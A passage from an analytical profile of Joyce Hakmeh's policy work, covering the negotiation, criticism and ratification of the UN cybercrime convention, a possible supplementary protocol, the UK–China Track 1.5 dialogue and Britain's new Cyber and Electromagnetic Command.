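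Chatham House's *Can a cybercrime convention for all be achieved?* (2022) focused particularly on developing countries. Western states already had the Budapest Convention, regional bodies such as Europol, and experienced investigators. Delegates from poorer countries said that cooperation often failed for lack of capacity rather than will. On this view, they had the most to lose if the talks collapsed. This is a good argument for assistance, but a treaty does not by itself pay for investigators or equipment, and several developed countries wanted their help to remain voluntary.

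The main dispute was about which crimes to include. Governments broadly agree on how to define cyber-dependent crimes, such as spreading malicious software, which cannot happen without computers. Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences, such as fraud, that people now also commit online. Almost any crime can fall into this category, since suspects and victims use phones and computers for nearly everything.

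The EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Australia wanted the treaty to include only a few cyber-enabled crimes, chiefly child sexual abuse and exploitation. Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted to include many more. This group's proposals included an offence of inciting "subversive or armed activities", and China proposed one on false information that could cause serious social disorder. India also favoured a wider scope, arguing that a narrow treaty would become outdated as technology changed. But many of the proposed offences concerned speech, and new devices do not make speech laws outdated. Chatham House warned that a long list would duplicate other treaties and help repressive governments justify prosecuting journalists and opponents.

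One possible compromise was to keep the list of offences short but allow states to share electronic evidence about many other crimes. The UN convention against organised crime already took roughly this approach. The compromise attracted states on both sides, but it moved the human rights problem from the definitions of crimes to the rules on evidence. By December 2023, Chatham House's *The UN cybercrime convention* (2023) was warning that states had also put many controversial elements back into the draft.

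### The final text: critics and defenders

The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. Its full title refers to sharing electronic evidence of "serious crimes", which the text defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. An analysis on the US legal site Lawfare called the convention essentially a mutual legal assistance treaty "for all crimes, not just cybercrime". This somewhat overstates its reach, given the four-year threshold, but the sharing of evidence for crimes other than cybercrime is the part of the treaty that matters most for human rights.

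One of the Saudi speech offences that Hakmeh examined in 2018, for example, carried up to five years in prison. The convention does not require other states to adopt that offence, but the sentence is long enough to make it a serious crime under the convention. If Saudi Arabia ratified, it could therefore ask another member for a suspect's data. The other government could refuse, for instance if it had substantial grounds for believing that the aim was to punish someone for their political opinions. The protection therefore depends on which government receives the request, and is weakest where both governments prosecute the same kinds of speech.

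ARTICLE 19 (2024), a charity that defends freedom of expression, argued that the agreed treaty text would let states legitimise and export abusive domestic laws, and would sometimes require them to cooperate with governments that have lower human rights standards. It also criticised the treaty for relying on a general human rights clause, Article 6, without specific safeguards for each investigative power.

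Even that clause was contentious. According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, Iraq asked the final session to delete the clause's second paragraph, Egypt wanted to remove the list of protected rights, and India proposed replacing "suppression" with "restriction". The paragraph survived, but the objections show how differently members may interpret it.

Their stronger reply is that Russia did not get the treaty it wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains that Moscow had sought offences of extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a treaty on hacking and fraud. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, sees the convention as an opportunity for many countries to improve cooperation. Governments that cannot or will not join the Budapest Convention would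 at least have a common procedure.

Some governments that support the treaty have accepted that its wording alone will not prevent abuse. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime*, member states committed to monitor the treaty and demand accountability from governments that use it against journalists, dissidents or security researchers. Hakmeh wrote the editorial for the September 2025 issue of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, which included Alexander Seger's article *The 'Hanoi Convention' against cybercrime*. Seger (2025), who for years ran the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, noted that fears for human rights and a free internet had been the main obstacle to such a treaty for more than 30 years, and asked whether the final text dealt with them sufficiently.

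### Signatures, ratifications and a possible protocol

The convention had 96 signatures and three ratifications by 4 December 2026, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States has not signed. Thirteen states, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway, signed within four days in September 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database Overheid.nl. A signature signals support but does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations.

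The Global Initiative had expected the 40 ratifications to come quickly after 72 states signed at the start. That now looks too optimistic, but parliaments are often slow to approve treaties, so a shortage of ratifications after one year does not mean governments have lost interest.

Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* gives the dates of the three ratifications and the reservations that came with them:

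| State | Ratified | Main reservations and declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 4 February 2026 | Not bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, or by recourse to the International Court of Justice |
| Azerbaijan | 15 April 2026 | Limits criminal liability for some offences, including by requiring serious harm; not bound by Article 63(2) |
| Vietnam | 17 April 2026 | Applies the treaty through its own law and on the basis of reciprocity; not bound by Article 63(2) |

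Article 63(2) covers taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, so none of the first three members has accepted that route. If other governments think one of them is abusing the treaty, they will have to rely mainly on diplomatic pressure.

Qatar's position is striking given Hakmeh's research on the Gulf. It rejected three articles, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law, national legislation and its social and cultural values. Qatar may still punish these acts under other rules, but its reservation weakens the claim that the treaty will harmonise criminal law, because offences against children were the cyber-enabled crimes that Western states most wanted to include.

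Governments have begun to discuss a supplementary protocol that would add offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and historical content, and includes a clause preserving the criminalisation of other harmful acts committed through ICTs. China has proposed making it an offence to intentionally spread false information with artificial intelligence. It also wants advertising, payment and technical services to face possible liability if they should have known their customers were criminals.

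The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap before anyone writes new offences. The British test is whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements also fail to cover the problem. Asking for evidence first is sensible, particularly as nobody has yet used the convention. It also matters for the defenders' case, since a broad protocol could give Russia much of what it failed to obtain in the original negotiations. States are due to consider in January 2027 whether to negotiate a protocol.

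They have also failed to agree on the role of outside organisations at future meetings of the convention's members. Proposals under discussion would affect how long observers keep their accreditation, when they may speak and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. A ban on naming countries would make it hard for a human rights group to report that a particular government had misused the treaty. The known texts about the treaty that carry Hakmeh's name are from 2023 and 2024, before the protocol proposals of 2026.

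### The UK–China dialogue and crisis simulations

Hakmeh convened and chaired the UK–China Cyber and Technology Track 1.5 Dialogue, whose subjects Chatham House describes as "sensitive technology and security issues". In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials and outside experts talk without formally negotiating. Officials can explain their government's concerns or try out an idea without making a commitment, and experts can raise points that diplomats might avoid.

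Little else about the dialogue is public. Chatham House and OXIL give no dates, participants, agendas or results, and they describe Hakmeh's role in nearly the same words, so OXIL may be repeating Chatham House's account. Her role as chair does suggest that people on both sides had some trust in her. The cybercrime treaty would have been an obvious topic because the UK and China disagreed strongly about speech offences, but there is no evidence that it came up.

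The crisis simulations are almost as poorly documented. According to Chatham House, Hakmeh designed and ran them for senior policymakers from several governments. In such exercises, the organisers present a developing incident and participants decide who is in charge, what to tell the public and when to ask other countries for help. This can reveal gaps in a plan, such as when two agencies each expect the other to act.

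Confidentiality is useful here because officials are unlikely to expose weaknesses in their own arrangements if the results will be published. However, outsiders also cannot tell whether any government changed its plans afterwards. The exercise in Singapore with Interpol is a partial exception, because Hakmeh and Saunders used it to develop their cybercrime framework, which they published.

### Britain's Cyber and Electromagnetic Command

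*CyberEM Command*, a Chatham House expert comment from June 2025 attributed to Hakmeh, is about military organisation. In its Strategic Defence Review, the UK had just announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to bring together work on computer networks, the electromagnetic spectrum (including radio and radar signals) and information operations. The army, navy, air force and Space Command had previously handled these in separate units.

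The comment welcomes the change as a possible "paradigm shift". Hacking, jamming and influence campaigns often occur together, so separate units may each see only part of an attack. A single command could also give NATO allies one British point of contact. The review committed £1 billion to a related project, the Digital Targeting Web, which would link weapon systems so that forces can share data and choose targets faster. The war in Ukraine was the main example of why such links matter. The comment also gives a peacetime reason, citing the defence secretary's figure that British military networks faced more than 90,000 cyberattacks in two years, all of them below the threshold of war.

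Offensive cyber operations will remain with the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the Ministry of Defence and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, rather than move to the new command. According to the comment, this clear division of labour should prevent duplication, but it also makes the reform less unified than its name implies. One body sets priorities and another conducts the attacks, so the arrangement will work only if they agree on what comes first.

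According to the comment, the Ministry of Defence would have to keep funding the command, recruit and retain skilled staff, connect old systems to new ones and get organisations with different cultures to cooperate. Otherwise the command could become "another well-intentioned reform that fails to meet its potential". These conditions are plausible, but they apply to most large defence projects. The comment gives no budget, staffing level or performance measure for judging later whether the government has met them, only the official aim of an initial operating capability by the end of 2025.

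Hakmeh's contributor page at Tech Policy Press has a biography but no articles. Her only known signed or recorded statements on artificial intelligence are brief advice in her 2020 paper with Shires and a four-page editorial for the *Journal of Cyber Policy* issue on AI governance.
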